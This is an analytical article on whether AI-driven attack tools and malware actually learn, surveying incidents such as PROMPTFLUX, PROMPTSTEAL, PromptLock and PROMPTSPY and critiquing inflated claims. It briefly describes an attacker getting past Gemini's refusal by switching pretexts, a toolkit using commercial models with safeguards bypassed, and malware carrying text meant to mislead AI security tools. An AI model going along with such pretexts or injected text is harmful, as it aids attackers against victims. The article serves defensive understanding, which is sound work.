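# Do AI attack tools learn and adapt? What incidents and tests show

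## What it means for an attack tool to learn or adapt

Computer attackers have long used programs that scan networks for weak points, guess passwords or copy themselves from one machine to the next. By 2025 some attackers had begun to connect these tools to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which can read and write text and computer code. Security companies and journalists often describe the resulting tools as learning from experience and adapting to their targets. Used loosely, those words can describe even a program that scrambles its own code at random, but in the strict sense they describe only a program that gets better at breaking into systems it has not encountered before.

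AI attack tools are in regular use, but a tool can breach many organisations without learning from one attack to the next. On November 30, 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued an alert about "agentic offensive frameworks", ready-made software for AI-driven attacks, after responding to numerous incidents at government bodies and operators of critical infrastructure, according to KIberblick's *CISA warnt vor KI-Angriffsframeworks* (2026). Earlier that month, Zorz (2026), in *Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework*, described a campaign in which attackers used one of these frameworks, Cairn, and gained access or data at 10 of at least 19 organisations. The underlying research is *Attackers Use Autonomous AI to Target Semiconductor, Defense and Civil Society Sectors* (2026) by Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks.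 CISA wrote in its alert that the frameworks "do not change the tactics, techniques, and procedures" of attackers, and KIberblick adds that they make attacks faster and broader.

### Agents, scaffolds and the people behind them

A language model on its own answers a request in one pass. An agent is a language model that acts in a loop, issuing a command, reading the result and choosing the next command. An agent asked to find out why a website is down might check whether the server answers, read the error message, open the log file that the message mentions and restart the program that failed. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) breaks the loop into planning, acting and observing, and does not count a system without such a loop as an AI agent. The paper uses "plans" to mean that an agent produces output that would count as planning if a person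 had produced it, and makes no claim about understanding or intent. "Learns" and "chooses" should be read the same way.

A model produces only text, so other software has to turn that text into action. This software is called the scaffold, and it gives the model tools, memory and instructions. Usage varies a little. Reid and colleagues call the part that runs the loop the "harness" and keep "scaffold" for the extras. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), a study by the AI company Anthropic, uses "scaffolding" for all the code and tooling around the model. The wider sense is more convenient for attack tools because outsiders can seldom tell the parts apart.

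Memory matters most to whether an attack tool can learn. A model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine its behaviour, normally stay fixed while people use it. During a session, the model can use the text it has read so far, including the results of its own commands. That text is lost when the session ends unless the scaffold saves some of it. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) describes this kind of memory as ranging from a simple record of the conversation to a store that the agent reads and writes over time.

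Only some attacks that use AI involve an agent. *A double-edged bleeding edge*, from the security company Sophos, classifies AI threats by how much a person leaves to the machine. In what Sophos calls AI-generated attacks, a model produces something, such as a fake website, and a person takes over from there. In AI-augmented attacks, an existing tool or operation uses a model while it runs. In AI-orchestrated attacks, a person sets the goal and an agent carries out the steps.

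When a command fails, a person can paste the error message into a chatbot and try the fix it suggests. The attack has then adapted, but a person decided to ask, judged the answer and chose to continue. An agent does all of this without a person. The two can look alike to the victim. In *Four ways AI has fundamentally changed the threat landscape in 2026*, written for the cloud security company Sysdig, Morin (2026) proposes timing as a clue, because people pause to think and agents do not. Ordinary scripts do not pause either, so speed alone is weak evidence. Morin also points to explanatory comments in the attackers' code of a kind that people rarely bother to write, but a model could have written the commented code in advance for a person to run.

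### Four kinds of change

Variation means that a tool's code or output differs from run to run, but the differences don't depend on what worked before. For example, a program that prints greeting cards might pick a different rhyme for each one, but it would keep picking rhymes the same way even if every recipient threw the card out.

Malware was changing its form to evade detection decades before language models. *Computer Virus—Antivirus Coevolution* (Nachenberg, 1997) describes how this developed. Early viruses spread exact copies of themselves, so antivirus programs could search files for a signature, a sequence of bytes that every copy shared. Virus writers then began encrypting the main body of the virus with a new key at each infection. The short routine that decrypted the body stayed the same, so antivirus programs searched for that instead. Later came polymorphic viruses, which carry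 a "mutation engine" that writes a new decryption routine for every infection. An early one, known as 1260, dates from 1990. Some engines could produce so many different routines that searching for fixed signatures became hopeless.

The engine wrote its next routine the same way whether antivirus software had caught or missed the last copy, and the body underneath stayed identical from infection to infection. Antivirus companies therefore ran a suspect file inside a simulated computer, waited for the virus to decrypt itself and then looked for the unchanging body. Only the people involved learned, virus writers by studying antivirus products and antivirus researchers by studying viruses. Claims about malware that rewrites itself with a language model need the same scrutiny, especially because a language model will usually word its output differently each time, even when the request is the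 same.

In-session adaptation means that, within one attack, the tool's next step depends on the result of the last. A car's navigation system does this when it reroutes around a closed road, though it may send the driver down the same closed road the next morning. Every agent can adapt in this way, because an agent works by repeatedly reading a result and choosing what to do next. Calling an agent adaptive in this sense therefore adds little information.

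Adaptation is a matter of degree. Even a simple script that tries a second password when the first one fails bases its next step on the last result, but its author wrote both branches beforehand. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) contrasts such pre-programmed rules with agents that can adjust to systems nobody prepared them for. These agents are more flexible, but they can still fail, and their flexibility does not show whether they retain anything afterwards.

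Retention across sessions means that a tool stores something from one attack and uses it in a later one. Similarly, a phone can save the password of a café's wireless network and connect by itself on the next visit, but it gets no better at joining networks it has never used. An agent might store a note, a list of addresses, or a procedure that worked. This material can save time, but it can also mislead the agent if it is wrong or the next target works differently.

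Self-improvement means that a tool changes its own instructions, scaffold or model weights and then succeeds more often on new targets. For example, a chess program can play thousands of games against itself, adjust the numbers it uses to score positions, and then beat opponents it has never faced. A program that rewrites its own instructions but does no better afterwards does not meet this definition.

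A formula from *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether agents get better at office and professional work through experience, helps to keep these apart:

(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = Uₙ(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ)

Here θ stands for the model's weights, s for everything the agent has saved outside the weights, e for its experience, and U for the procedure that turns experience into changes. The subscript n numbers the updates. Pure in-session adaptation adds only to the text of the current session and leaves θ and s unchanged. Retention changes s. Self-improvement changes θ or s in a way that raises later success. A polymorphic virus fits this scheme oddly because it rewrites part of itself at each infection, but e doesn't affect how it does so.

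The same paper distinguishes all of this from *recursive* self-improvement, in which the retained changes improve U itself, so the agent becomes better at improving itself. An attack tool could meet the definition of self-improvement with a fixed U, so evidence that a tool improves itself is not evidence that it does so recursively.

### A test for learning

Evidence that an attack tool retains information is much easier to find than evidence that it improves. *Continual Learning Exam* says of agents in general that stored state lets them continue their work but does not by itself establish that experience has made them more capable. A tool has learned if its success on comparable new targets rises with experience while the model, the token budget and the amount of human help stay the same. The token budget is the amount of text, counted in tokens (words or pieces of words), that a model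 may read and write during one attempt.

The word "new" matters in that sentence because a tool that gets into one server on its fourth try may have learned something about that server without learning anything that helps with others. *Evolving Memory, Learning to Meta-Control* (2026), a study of agents that build up experience from task to task, therefore reports both the share of tasks an agent solves on the first attempt as its experience accumulates and the share it solves within four attempts, which also gives credit for retrying the same task. Only the first-attempt figure, tracked over time, is relevant to the test.

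Researchers also need something to compare the tool with. *Learn Now, Use Next, Trust Later* (2026) compares learning agents with a "static" version that carries nothing over between episodes, and keeps the weights of its own agents fixed. If both versions improve, something other than learning is the cause. However, each task appears five times, so part of any advantage may come from repeating the same task. The cleanest test of an attack tool would run two copies against the same series of new targets and wipe one copy's memory after each target.

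Without a comparison of this kind, a rising success rate has at least four explanations that involve no learning by the tool.

An attack tool may improve because somebody installed a newer model. Reid and colleagues attribute the rapid rise in agents' abilities since late 2024 to better models combined with better software around them, so a tool that attacks in spring and again in autumn may well do better the second time even if it kept no memory of the first attack. Such improvement doesn't show that the tool learned, because the change came from outside. If a tool instead retrained its own weights on records of its past attacks, the changed model would be what it learned.

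The tool may have done better because it had more computing power. *When Agents Slow Down* (Liu, Mang and colleagues, 2026) shows how much repeated guessing can help. Suppose one system makes n independent attempts at a problem and keeps its best, while another makes m. Each of the n + m attempts is equally likely to be the best of all, so the system with n attempts wins with probability n/(n + m). On the Elo scale, which is used to rate chess players, that is a lead of 400 × log₁₀(n/m) points. Ten attempts beat a single attempt ten times out of eleven, a lead of 400 points, even though nothing passes from one attempt to the next.

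Liu and colleagues then measured four coding agents against that line on fourteen open-ended programming and research problems, with up to 100 million tokens per session. Several agents beat the line at small budgets, but by the largest budgets all four had fallen below it in the pooled results, which means that starting afresh would have worked better than continuing. The strongest human contestants on some of the same problems kept improving faster than the line. These were optimisation problems, not break-ins, and the agents ran on models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, which later releases may surpass. The same comparison can still be applied to attack tools. A tool with ten times the tokens should do better anyway, so only a gain beyond what independent attempts would bring suggests that it draws on its own history. The token count should also include what the agent spends on extracting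 and refining its lessons, as it does in *Evolving Memory, Learning to Meta-Control*.

If an attack tool performs better from one attack to the next, a person may have improved it in between. In one case, an attacker's agent accidentally exposed the attacker's working files to the internet. Unit 42 examined the files and found that the attacker had written custom procedures for the agent and was still refining its configuration. If the agent's results had improved over those weeks, the attacker's changes would have been an obvious possible cause.

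Or the targets may have become easier. In that same case, all of the agent's own attempts failed because settings on the target systems blocked them. Unit 42 judged that systems with weaker default settings would have been vulnerable, so the same agent would have succeeded more often against them without changing.

### Where the evidence comes from

Public knowledge about AI attack tools comes from a handful of sources. Malware samples are copies of the attackers' programs. Telemetry is the data that security products, servers and model providers record automatically, including logs of requests to models. Researchers also set up decoy systems, called honeypots, to study what attackers do, and they run controlled tests. Occasionally, investigators seize or stumble on an attacker's own files. Each source shows some kinds of change but not others.

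| Evidence | Changes it can reveal | What it tends to hide |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Malware samples | Variation between copies; code that would permit the other changes | Whether that code ever ran, and whether it helped |
| Telemetry from victims' systems | Variation; in-session adaptation | The model, its instructions, saved memory, any person involved |
| Honeypots | Variation; in-session adaptation; hints of retention if the same attacker returns | The same, and how the attacker behaves on real systems |
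| Providers' logs | In-session adaptation; retention, where saved notes turn up in later requests | Work with other models; often the outcome of the attack |
| Attackers' own files | In-session adaptation; retention; changes made by hand | Whatever the attacker deleted or never logged |
| Controlled tests | All four, if the design allows for it | How attackers behave outside the laboratory |

When a developer repeatedly revises malware, the resulting samples can look like one program changing itself. Unit 42's *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026) describes seven builds of a ransomware program called FunkSec, all compiled within six days in January 2025. File paths left inside the builds suggest that a developer kept reworking one code base, probably with a language model's help.

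Telemetry and honeypots record an attack as it arrives, including the failed command, the changed command and the time between them, so they are good at catching in-session adaptation. Morin, for example, reports a corrected login attempt within 31 seconds of a failed one. These records cannot show what the tool saved afterwards, or whether it had encountered the same error a week before.

Providers' logs show more directly how attackers use AI models. Guru and colleagues classified 832 accounts banned by Anthropic according to how their owners had used the model. They found that 69% used it to develop malware or other capabilities, while only 6.5% used it for lateral movement, which means moving from one machine to others inside a network. Most of these attackers therefore used the model to prepare attacks that a person still had to carry out. The accounts were not a random sample, because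 the company chose cases with enough detail to classify. A provider also can't see what attackers do after they switch to a rival's model or run one privately. The attacker with the exposed files, for example, had set up models from several companies.

Standard attack labels help little in judging whether a tool learns or adapts. In June 2026 Guru and colleagues noted that MITRE ATT&CK, the catalogue of attacker behaviour that most security teams use, had no entries for attacks in which an agent makes the decisions. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) lists AI-focused and AI-enabled techniques among its October additions. But a technique label records what an attacker did, so a tool's first attack can get the same labels as its hundredth.

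An attacker's own files are the richest and rarest evidence from real attacks. They can include full session logs and the stored procedures that later sessions would use. But Unit 42 recovered no chat logs from one of the attacker's tools, whose settings limited storage, and for the main agent session it could not recover any operator instructions beyond the initial task. The test for learning has to hold human help constant, among other things, and these files leave it unclear how much a human helped.

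Controlled tests commonly take two forms. A capture-the-flag exercise, or CTF, is a security puzzle in which breaking into a system reveals a hidden string, the "flag", as proof of success. A cyber range is a simulated network where a person or an agent can carry out a multi-step attack and researchers can score it safely. In either setting, researchers can hold the model, the token budget and the human help constant, and supply fresh targets of known difficulty. Most tests of agents don't use this control to study learning. They present and score each task independently, as *Continual Learning Exam* observes of general benchmarks, so a high score doesn't show whether the agent would have done better after earlier attempts.

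## Claims of self-changing malware, and what the code did

Several of the boldest claims about attack tools that learn date from 2025. They came from security companies, coverage of a toolkit sold to criminals, and a paper with a university's name on it. That same year, security researchers found malware that calls a language model while it runs, so the claims can be compared with actual code.

### An agent that improves and a toolkit that adapts

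Palo Alto Networks' *Unit 42 Develops Agentic AI Attack Framework*, a May 2025 blog post, describes AI agents as capable of "learning from outcomes" and "iteratively improving their performance without human intervention". SC Media attributes the post to Sam Rubin of Unit 42. Taken literally, this describes self-improvement.

The post reports no attacker's tool that did this. It lists ways Unit 42 had seen attackers use AI, such as imitating employees on calls to a help desk, negotiating ransoms and searching victims' systems for passwords. None of these requires a tool to learn. The post describes learning only in made-up examples, with one or more for each stage of an attack. In one, a finance chief ignores a phishing email, so the agent rewrites it in a more casual tone and tries another channel, which would be in-session adaptation. In another, malware "retrains itself on evasion techniques"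 after security software flags it. This could count as self-improvement if the retrained version then did better on new machines, but the post describes no test of that.

In Unit 42's own testing, a simulated ransomware attack took 25 minutes from the first break-in to the theft of data, which the company calls a hundredfold increase in speed. (Ransomware encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can demand payment for unlocking them.) The baseline is probably the average of two days that Unit 42 gives for real attacks in 2024, since two days is about 115 times as long as 25 minutes. But by the company's figures, one real attack in five already took less than an hour. A single fast run also doesn't show that the next one would be faster. Near the end of its post, Unit 42 acknowledges that AI was still "an amplifier for traditional attack techniques".

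Xanthorox, an AI toolkit for criminals, appeared on darknet forums in early 2025. Infosecurity Magazine's *Darknet’s Xanthorox AI Offers Customizable Tools for Hackers* (2025) described it as a system of five specialised language models, hosted on private servers and built for "highly adaptive" attacks. Kris Bondi, head of the security company Mimoto, told the magazine that attackers might treat even a 10% success rate as "a starting point on which to learn and improve". The article mentions no attack with Xanthorox, so the 10% success rate and any improvement on it were hypothetical.

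The claim that Xanthorox ran on private models was doubtful too. In February 2026, *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), a report by Google Threat Intelligence Group, which tracks attackers, stated that Xanthorox relied on commercial models, with their safeguards bypassed, and on open-source software. Somebody who resells access to another company's model does not normally control its weights, so if Xanthorox got better over time, the obvious explanation would be that the model's developer had released a new version. The toolkit could still have saved notes from one attack for use in the next, but neither Google nor the magazine describes it doing so.

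### The 80% figure

In *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race*, an April 2025 working paper, Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues wrote that AI drove 80% of ransomware attacks and described threats that "think, learn, and execute". Two of the four authors worked at MIT's Sloan business school and two at Safe Security, a company that sells software for managing cyber risk.

Siegel and colleagues reached the percentage by labelling certain ransomware groups "AI-enabled" and counting every attack by those groups, rather than looking for AI in individual attacks. This gave 2,272 attacks out of 2,811, or 80.83%. Under that method, a group that had once used a chatbot to polish a phishing email would have all its attacks counted.

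The paper's tables suggest a second flaw. The 2,272 attacks are the combined 2024 totals of eight groups, led by LockBit with 815. The paper gives 2,811 as the number of all recorded ransomware attacks in 2023 and 2024, but the 2024 attacks in its table of the top ten "AI associated" ransomware groups also add up to 2,811. The ten are the same eight groups plus Play, with 340 attacks, and Medusa, with 199. So the 80% appears to be the share of eight large groups among ten large groups, which leaves out every other ransomware gang. Even if the eight had used AI in every attack, the figure would not show how much ransomware involved AI.

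The evidence for the labels was also thin. For a group called Akira, the paper cites a web page whose title describes the group as "poised to unleash AI-driven attacks in 2025", a forecast for the year after the count. As examples of ransomware that learns how security software behaves, the paper gives Maze, which regularly changed its code, and LockBit 3.0, which looks for security software and turns it off. Neither behavior demonstrates learning, since changing code is just variation and a programmer can write the instructions for turning off security software into the malware beforehand. The paper even counts WannaCry and NotPetya, two self-spreading programs from 2017, as AI-powered.

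Security researchers objected to the paper. Kevin Beaumont, who monitors many of the groups, called it "absolutely ridiculous" and said that it offered no evidence for describing almost every major ransomware group as using AI, according to TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward*. Marcus Hutchins wrote that "used AI" effectively meant any use at all, and that the paper never explained its basis for claiming even that. Hutchins, who tracked many of the named groups for a living, said that they did not use AI. He added that some had died out before 2023, one of them before the first GPT model existed.

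That last objection applies to the paper's examples more than to its count, because all eight of the counted groups have recorded attacks in 2024. Beaumont and Hutchins didn't publish data of their own in these posts either, and an outsider who tracks a gang can't see everything its members type into a chatbot. The true share of ransomware attacks that involve AI may be well above zero, but the criticism of the method doesn't depend on that share. Infosecurity Magazine's *Why ‘AI-Powered’ Cyber-Attacks Are Not a Serious Threat …Yet*, an opinion article, adds that the leading groups develop their ransomware in-house, so a group's use of AI for some other task is weak evidence about its malware.

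MIT Sloan removed the paper from its site and posted a note that it was "being updated based on some recent reviews". Siegel, the lead author, said its main points were that the use of AI in ransomware attacks is increasing, that "we should find a way to measure it", and that companies can prepare. This far more modest position amounts to admitting that a good measure did not yet exist. MIT announced a revised version, according to Techzine's *Report on AI-driven ransomware gave misleading picture*. MIT Sloan also removed references to the paper from its own article on the subject, Church's *AI cyberattacks and three pillars for defense*, according to an editor's note there.

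Meanwhile, other publications had repeated the number. In September, Sivesind (2025) wrote in *When Ransomware Meets AI* that AI had "powered" the 2,272 attacks and that attackers were deploying agents able to adapt whole ransomware campaigns. Safe Security also had a commercial interest in the theme. Its *Emerging Threats in Cybersecurity* goes straight from the speed of AI attacks to the company's own product for estimating them.

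### Google's "new operational phase"

In November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) announced "a new operational phase of AI abuse", and Google had actual programs to examine. Google argued that attackers had until then used AI mostly to be more productive, for instance to get technical help while preparing an attack. Now it had found malware that sends requests to a language model during the attack and runs whatever code the model returns. A Russian state group had already used one such program in a live operation.

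The change matters to defenders because conventional malware carries its instructions with it, so an analyst who captures a copy can usually work out what it will do. If a model supplies the instructions on demand, the captured copy may contain little more than the request for them. Google called this a significant step toward "more autonomous and adaptive malware", but also described it as nascent. News coverage tended to omit that qualification. CIO Dive, for example, reported that new strains of malware "use AI to grow and change in real time".

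Google listed five programs:

| Program | Purpose | What a language model does while it runs | Status according to Google |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FRUITSHELL | Remote control of a computer | Nothing; the program contains text meant to mislead AI-based security tools | Observed in operations |
| PROMPTFLUX | Installing malware behind a decoy | Rewrites the program's code | Experimental |
| PROMPTLOCK | Ransomware | Writes scripts that search, copy and encrypt files | Experimental |
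| PROMPTSTEAL | Theft of documents | Writes commands that collect files and system information | Observed in operations |
| QUIETVAULT | Theft of software developers' credentials | Helps search the victim's computer for more secrets | Observed in operations |

Only PROMPTSTEAL and QUIETVAULT used a model while running and had also been found in real operations. QUIETVAULT uses AI tools that the victim has already installed. These tools may well work in a loop and adjust their search to what they find, but Google's short description doesn't establish that they did so here.

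### PROMPTFLUX: rewriting without feedback

PROMPTFLUX, which Google identified in early June 2025, comes closest to the popular idea of malware that rewrites itself. A component named "Thinking Robot" periodically requests new code from Gemini, Google's language model, to help the program evade antivirus software. Another version prompts Gemini to rewrite the entire program every hour. Google inferred that the developer wanted a "metamorphic script that can evolve over time". Unlike the polymorphic viruses of the 1990s, a metamorphic program changes its whole body, so antivirus software has no constant part to detect.

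The samples did not replace their own code. The developer had turned the function that would have done this into a comment, which the computer ignores. The program still saved Gemini's answers to a log file. It also limited how often it contacted Gemini, which Google took as another sign of testing. Google concluded that PROMPTFLUX was still in development and could not compromise a victim's computer or network.

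Nothing in Google's account suggests that PROMPTFLUX sent Gemini information about which earlier versions antivirus software had caught. Without that information, Gemini could not select disguises that work. The hourly version builds each copy from the last one, so the code could drift a long way from the original. But biological evolution also needs selection, and Google describes no step in which the program compares versions and keeps the better ones. PROMPTFLUX therefore belongs under variation, and even the evidence for variation mostly shows what the malware's author intended.

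The disguises might still have improved if Google had released a better version of the Gemini model PROMPTFLUX used, because the malware requested whichever stable release was current.

Google disabled the accounts and other assets behind PROMPTFLUX and used what it had found to strengthen Gemini and the classifiers that screen requests for misuse. David Sancho, a researcher at the security company Trend Micro, told O’Flaherty (2025), in *AI Autopsy*, that new infections were already ineffective because Google had cut off the access keys. He considered the approach weak for future malware because access could be cut off again. It also isn't especially stealthy, since, as Sancho noted, a connection to Gemini stands out on a network where nobody uses it.

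Tony Gee of the consultancy 3B Data Security cited Hutchins's argument that PROMPTFLUX contains no information on how to evade antivirus software and simply prompts Gemini, which has none either. "So in short, it doesn't work," Gee said. The point about Gemini may not hold for later models, which write far better code than the small, early-generation model PROMPTFLUX used. A better model could write better disguises, but it would still get no information about which ones had failed.

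John Hultquist, the chief analyst of Google's team, agreed that most of the malware was experimental. He called it "a step forward from hypothetical" and expected it to become practical soon. He and the critics disagreed more about how much the code indicated about the future than about what it did in 2025.

### PROMPTSTEAL: a model in a live operation

PROMPTSTEAL is stronger evidence that hackers use such malware in real attacks. Also in June 2025, Google identified APT28, a hacking group backed by the Russian government, using the program against Ukraine. CERT-UA, Ukraine's computer emergency response team, had reported it under the name LAMEHUG. Google said this was the first time it had seen malware query a language model in a live operation.

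PROMPTSTEAL poses as an image generator. While the victim answers questions about the picture they want, the program sends requests in the background to Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an openly available model hosted on the platform Hugging Face. The requests are for commands that gather information about the computer and copy documents from certain folders. PROMPTSTEAL runs the commands and sends what they collect to a server the attackers control.

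PROMPTSTEAL executes the model's output "blindly", according to Google. The stolen material goes to the attackers, and Google describes no step that returns any of it to the model, so the model would receive no sign that a command had failed and could not generate another in response. PROMPTSTEAL is not an agent in the sense used here because it has no loop. The wording of its commands might vary from one computer to another, but their aims are fixed. An ordinary script could have done the same job, although a defender would have found its commands written out in the file.

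Google found newer samples of PROMPTSTEAL that hid their code better and contacted the attackers by a different method. It described these changes as continued development, which suggests that APT28's programmers made them. Google reported no countermeasure of its own against the malware, which used a model hosted on another company's platform.

The February 2026 report describes an even clearer case of people improving the malware. HONESTCUE, which Google first saw in September 2025, uses Gemini to write the code for its second stage, which downloads and starts further malware. Google examined many samples and found small changes from one to the next. A single user had submitted them to VirusTotal, a website that checks uploaded files with dozens of antivirus programs. Google concluded that one person or a small group was probably testing a proof of concept. As with the FunkSec builds, the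 developer probably made the changes between samples. HONESTCUE itself can at most produce variations of the second-stage code, because its request to Gemini is fixed.

People also learned how to get answers from the models. Google's November report describes an attacker linked to China who asked Gemini for help and was refused. The attacker tried a different pretext, got an answer and then kept using that pretext for other tasks. Google wrote that the attacker "appeared to learn from this interaction", which is learning by a person rather than by the AI tool.

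By February 2026, Google's overall assessment had become more restrained. Google said it had not seen state-backed groups achieve "breakthrough capabilities", and that experiments with AI-enabled malware had not produced "revolutionary paradigm shifts".

### PromptLock: a university prototype

One of the five programs on Google's list came from a laboratory at New York University (NYU). In late August 2025, the security company ESET announced that it had found the first known AI-powered ransomware in samples on VirusTotal, and named it PromptLock. The samples' origin became known within days. Md Raz, an NYU doctoral student and lead author of *Ransomware 3.0* (2025), told CyberScoop that his team had uploaded its prototype during final testing (*NYU team behind AI-powered malware dubbed ‘PromptLock’*). ESET found it without knowing where it came from.

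Accounts differ on how badly ESET misjudged PromptLock. *Google Uncovers Malware Using LLMs to Operate and Evade Detection*, from NYU's Tandon School of Engineering, says that ESET initially mistook it for an active threat. But ESET's *First known AI-powered ransomware uncovered* (2025) says that nobody had seen the program in actual attacks and that it was probably a proof of concept or unfinished work. ESET's press release (2025) also calls it a proof of concept, below a headline about the first AI-powered ransomware. CyberScoop nevertheless reported that ESET claimed to have found it "in the wild", and Raz said that this presentation helped make the coverage so widespread. ESET updated its post on September 3 to mention the NYU study, but stood by its claim to have found the first known case of AI-powered ransomware.

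Some of the confusion remained. Google's November entry for PromptLock describes it as an experimental proof of concept but doesn't mention the university. NYU Tandon then wrote that Google's findings confirmed that attackers were creating "similar malware". PROMPTSTEAL supports that statement, but not all five of Google's programs are the work of attackers, because PromptLock is NYU's own prototype.

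The prototype did more with a model than PROMPTFLUX or PROMPTSTEAL did. It used a freely available OpenAI model to write scripts that list the files on a computer, inspect them, copy some and encrypt others. *Ransomware 3.0* reports that in controlled tests the system found most of the relevant files, wrote scripts that ran reliably and tailored its ransom notes to the victim. CyberScoop quotes the paper's description of a "closed-loop attack campaign without human involvement". PromptLock showed a limited form of in-session adaptation in the laboratory, because what it found in its search shaped its later steps, including the ransom note. It also showed variation, according to Raz, who said that the model writes "completely different code each time".

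The prototype could not install itself permanently on a computer, spread to other machines or use advanced evasion methods. NYU Tandon's *The crazy, true story behind the first AI-powered ransomware* adds that it does not work outside the laboratory. Neither the paper's conclusions nor ESET's analysis mentions the prototype saving anything from one victim to use on the next.

Varying the scripts also did not keep the program hidden for long. According to Raz, none of the major antivirus products detected it when his team uploaded it. Martin Kraemer of the security company KnowBe4 told O'Flaherty that more than a third of the leading scanners detected it by November. The scripts change with every run, but the program that requests them stays the same, so scanners can search for it.

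PromptLock avoids one of Sancho's objections because its model can run on hardware that the attacker controls, so no company can stop it by cancelling an access key. The opinion article in Infosecurity Magazine replies that such models can be less reliable than the best commercial ones, a drawback that shrinks as freely available models improve. It also argues that ransomware programmers improve their products by seeing what works in real attacks, whereas code straight from a chatbot has never been tested this way. An attack tool could in principle collect such experience itself, but none of these programs did.

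### PROMPTSPY: acting on what the screen shows

ESET discovered PROMPTSPY, Android malware that gives an attacker remote access to a phone. The malware sends an AI model information about the state of the victim's device. Earlier reports described a narrow use of Gemini, to help the malware stay active on the phone. In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group published a fuller analysis in *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) and found a more general design.

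PROMPTSPY turns the visible screen into a text description of its buttons and other elements and sends this to Gemini with a goal. Gemini returns an action, such as a tap or a swipe, and a position on the screen, and the malware carries out the gesture. This helps an attacker because phones differ in size and layout, and a script with fixed positions might hit the right button on one phone and miss it on another. The goal comes from a separate part of the program, so Google believed the developers wanted to use the same mechanism for several kinds of task.

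The screen shows the result of each gesture, so PROMPTSPY adapts within a session if it sends the new screen to Gemini before making the next gesture. PROMPTSTEAL would run its commands the same way whatever happened. In its analysis, Google mainly describes what the code can do. It doesn't report how many phones PROMPTSPY infected, how often Gemini chose the right gesture or whether the malware recovered when a gesture failed.

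Some of PROMPTSPY's other features could look like learning. The malware can record a victim's PIN or unlock pattern and replay it later to get back into the phone. This is retention if the attacker returns in a later session, but ordinary spyware could do it without a language model, and the recording wouldn't help with anyone else's phone. The operators can also remotely switch the malware to new servers and new Gemini access keys. A defender who has just blocked a server may think the malware found a way around the block, when a person sent it a new address.

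Google disabled the assets connected with PROMPTSPY and found no apps containing it in its app store. Android's built-in protection blocks the known versions. In the same report, Google presents PROMPTSPY as a sign of a shift toward "autonomous attack orchestration". The design supports this for moving around a phone's screens, and Google doesn't claim that the malware gets better at it with practice. (The report's brief look back at older malware appears to swap the descriptions of PROMPTFLUX and HONESTCUE. Google's original analyses are the better guide to both.)

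The May report also describes attackers who gave their AI tools a form of memory. Some experimented with an add-on that supplies a model with lessons from more than 85,000 security flaws collected by the Chinese platform WooYun between 2010 and 2016. Google expected this to help the model spot flaws it would otherwise miss. Those lessons came from human bug hunters, however, and Google doesn't mention the tool adding any of its own.

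Another case comes closer to a tool that itself retains what it learns. A suspected China-linked attacker used Hexstrike, software that lets an agent operate hacking tools, against a Japanese technology firm and an East Asian cybersecurity platform. The attacker combined it with Graphiti, a memory system that stores facts and the links between them and tracks how they change over time. This gave the agent a lasting record of systems it could try to attack. The agent also switched between scanning tools by itself. Google does not report whether the agent carried anything over from one victim to the other, or whether the memory improved its performance.

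## Counting AI attackers: malware samples, a honeypot and an incident ledger

Individual programs such as PROMPTSTEAL show that AI malware exists, but not how common it is. Three projects have tried to count AI attackers. A security company searched its customers' computers for AI-related malware, a research organisation ran decoy servers that test visitors for signs of a language model, and a newsletter writer compiled published reports of attacks. The decoy servers recorded three confirmed AI agents in more than 16 million interactions, while the published reports, which cover less than eleven months of 2026, describe 79 attacks in which AI itself did at least part of the attacking.

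### Twelve samples out of 405

For its August 2026 study, Unit 42 collected 405 malware samples from Palo Alto Networks' own analysis service, VirusTotal and published research. A program qualified if it used AI, if AI played a part in its delivery or if it merely carried AI branding. The samples ranged from ransomware that relied on a language model to cryptocurrency miners with "ChatGPT" in the file name.

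Each sample had its own hash, a string of characters calculated from a file's contents and used to identify it. The researchers searched for these hashes in records from customers' computers and found 12 of them, or 3%, all of which had set off alerts. A separate search of files that customers' firewalls and security software had sent in for analysis found about 15 to 20.

Most of the other 97% had probably never been part of an attack. Unit 42 sorts them into three groups but gives no figure for each. The largest consists of demonstrations and research code. Some of these programs could attack only the computer they ran on or a private test network, and some demanded ransom payments to a Bitcoin address from which nobody could withdraw the money. Another group came from companies that were testing their own defences and uploaded the same file several times within a short period, often during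 office hours. The rest was ordinary malware disguised as an AI product to get people to install it, and it can harm anyone who does.

AI also played a modest part in the 12 samples that did reach customers:

| Program | Samples | What it does | Connection with AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FunkSec | 8 | Encrypts files for ransom | Several research teams think a language model helped to write it |
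| Recipe Lister | 1 | Opens a back door behind a fake recipe app | Unit 42 classes it as a fake AI application |
| Oyster | 1 | Opens a back door behind a fake Dropbox installer | Unit 42 says attackers use AI to write this kind of delivery code |
| Rhadamanthys | 1 | Steals information | Earlier reports linked it to a chain of infection that used AI |
| Fake component of a security product | 1 | Keeps malware active on a computer | It arrived alongside AI-themed bait |

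(The study's text mentions seven FunkSec builds, but its list of hashes has eight, and only eight brings the total to 12.)

Unit 42 doesn't describe any of the 12 as contacting a language model while running. In its summary, it writes that the AI component "changes how the code is authored, not how it executes". The study was meant to cover everything up to malware with an agent inside, but on customers' computers it found malware that people had written or delivered with AI's help, or advertised with AI's name.

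The 3% is a share of files, which can differ greatly from a share of attacks. Recipe Lister was one of the 405 files, but it appeared at more than 50 organisations and triggered over 9,600 alerts. FunkSec's developer produced eight files by rebuilding one program.

The data also ends more than a year before the study came out. The records from customers' computers cover December 2024 to June 2025, and the firewall data also ends in June 2025. Google first saw HONESTCUE, malware that uses Gemini to write its second stage, in September 2025, so this search would have missed it even if it had infected thousands of Palo Alto Networks' customers that autumn.

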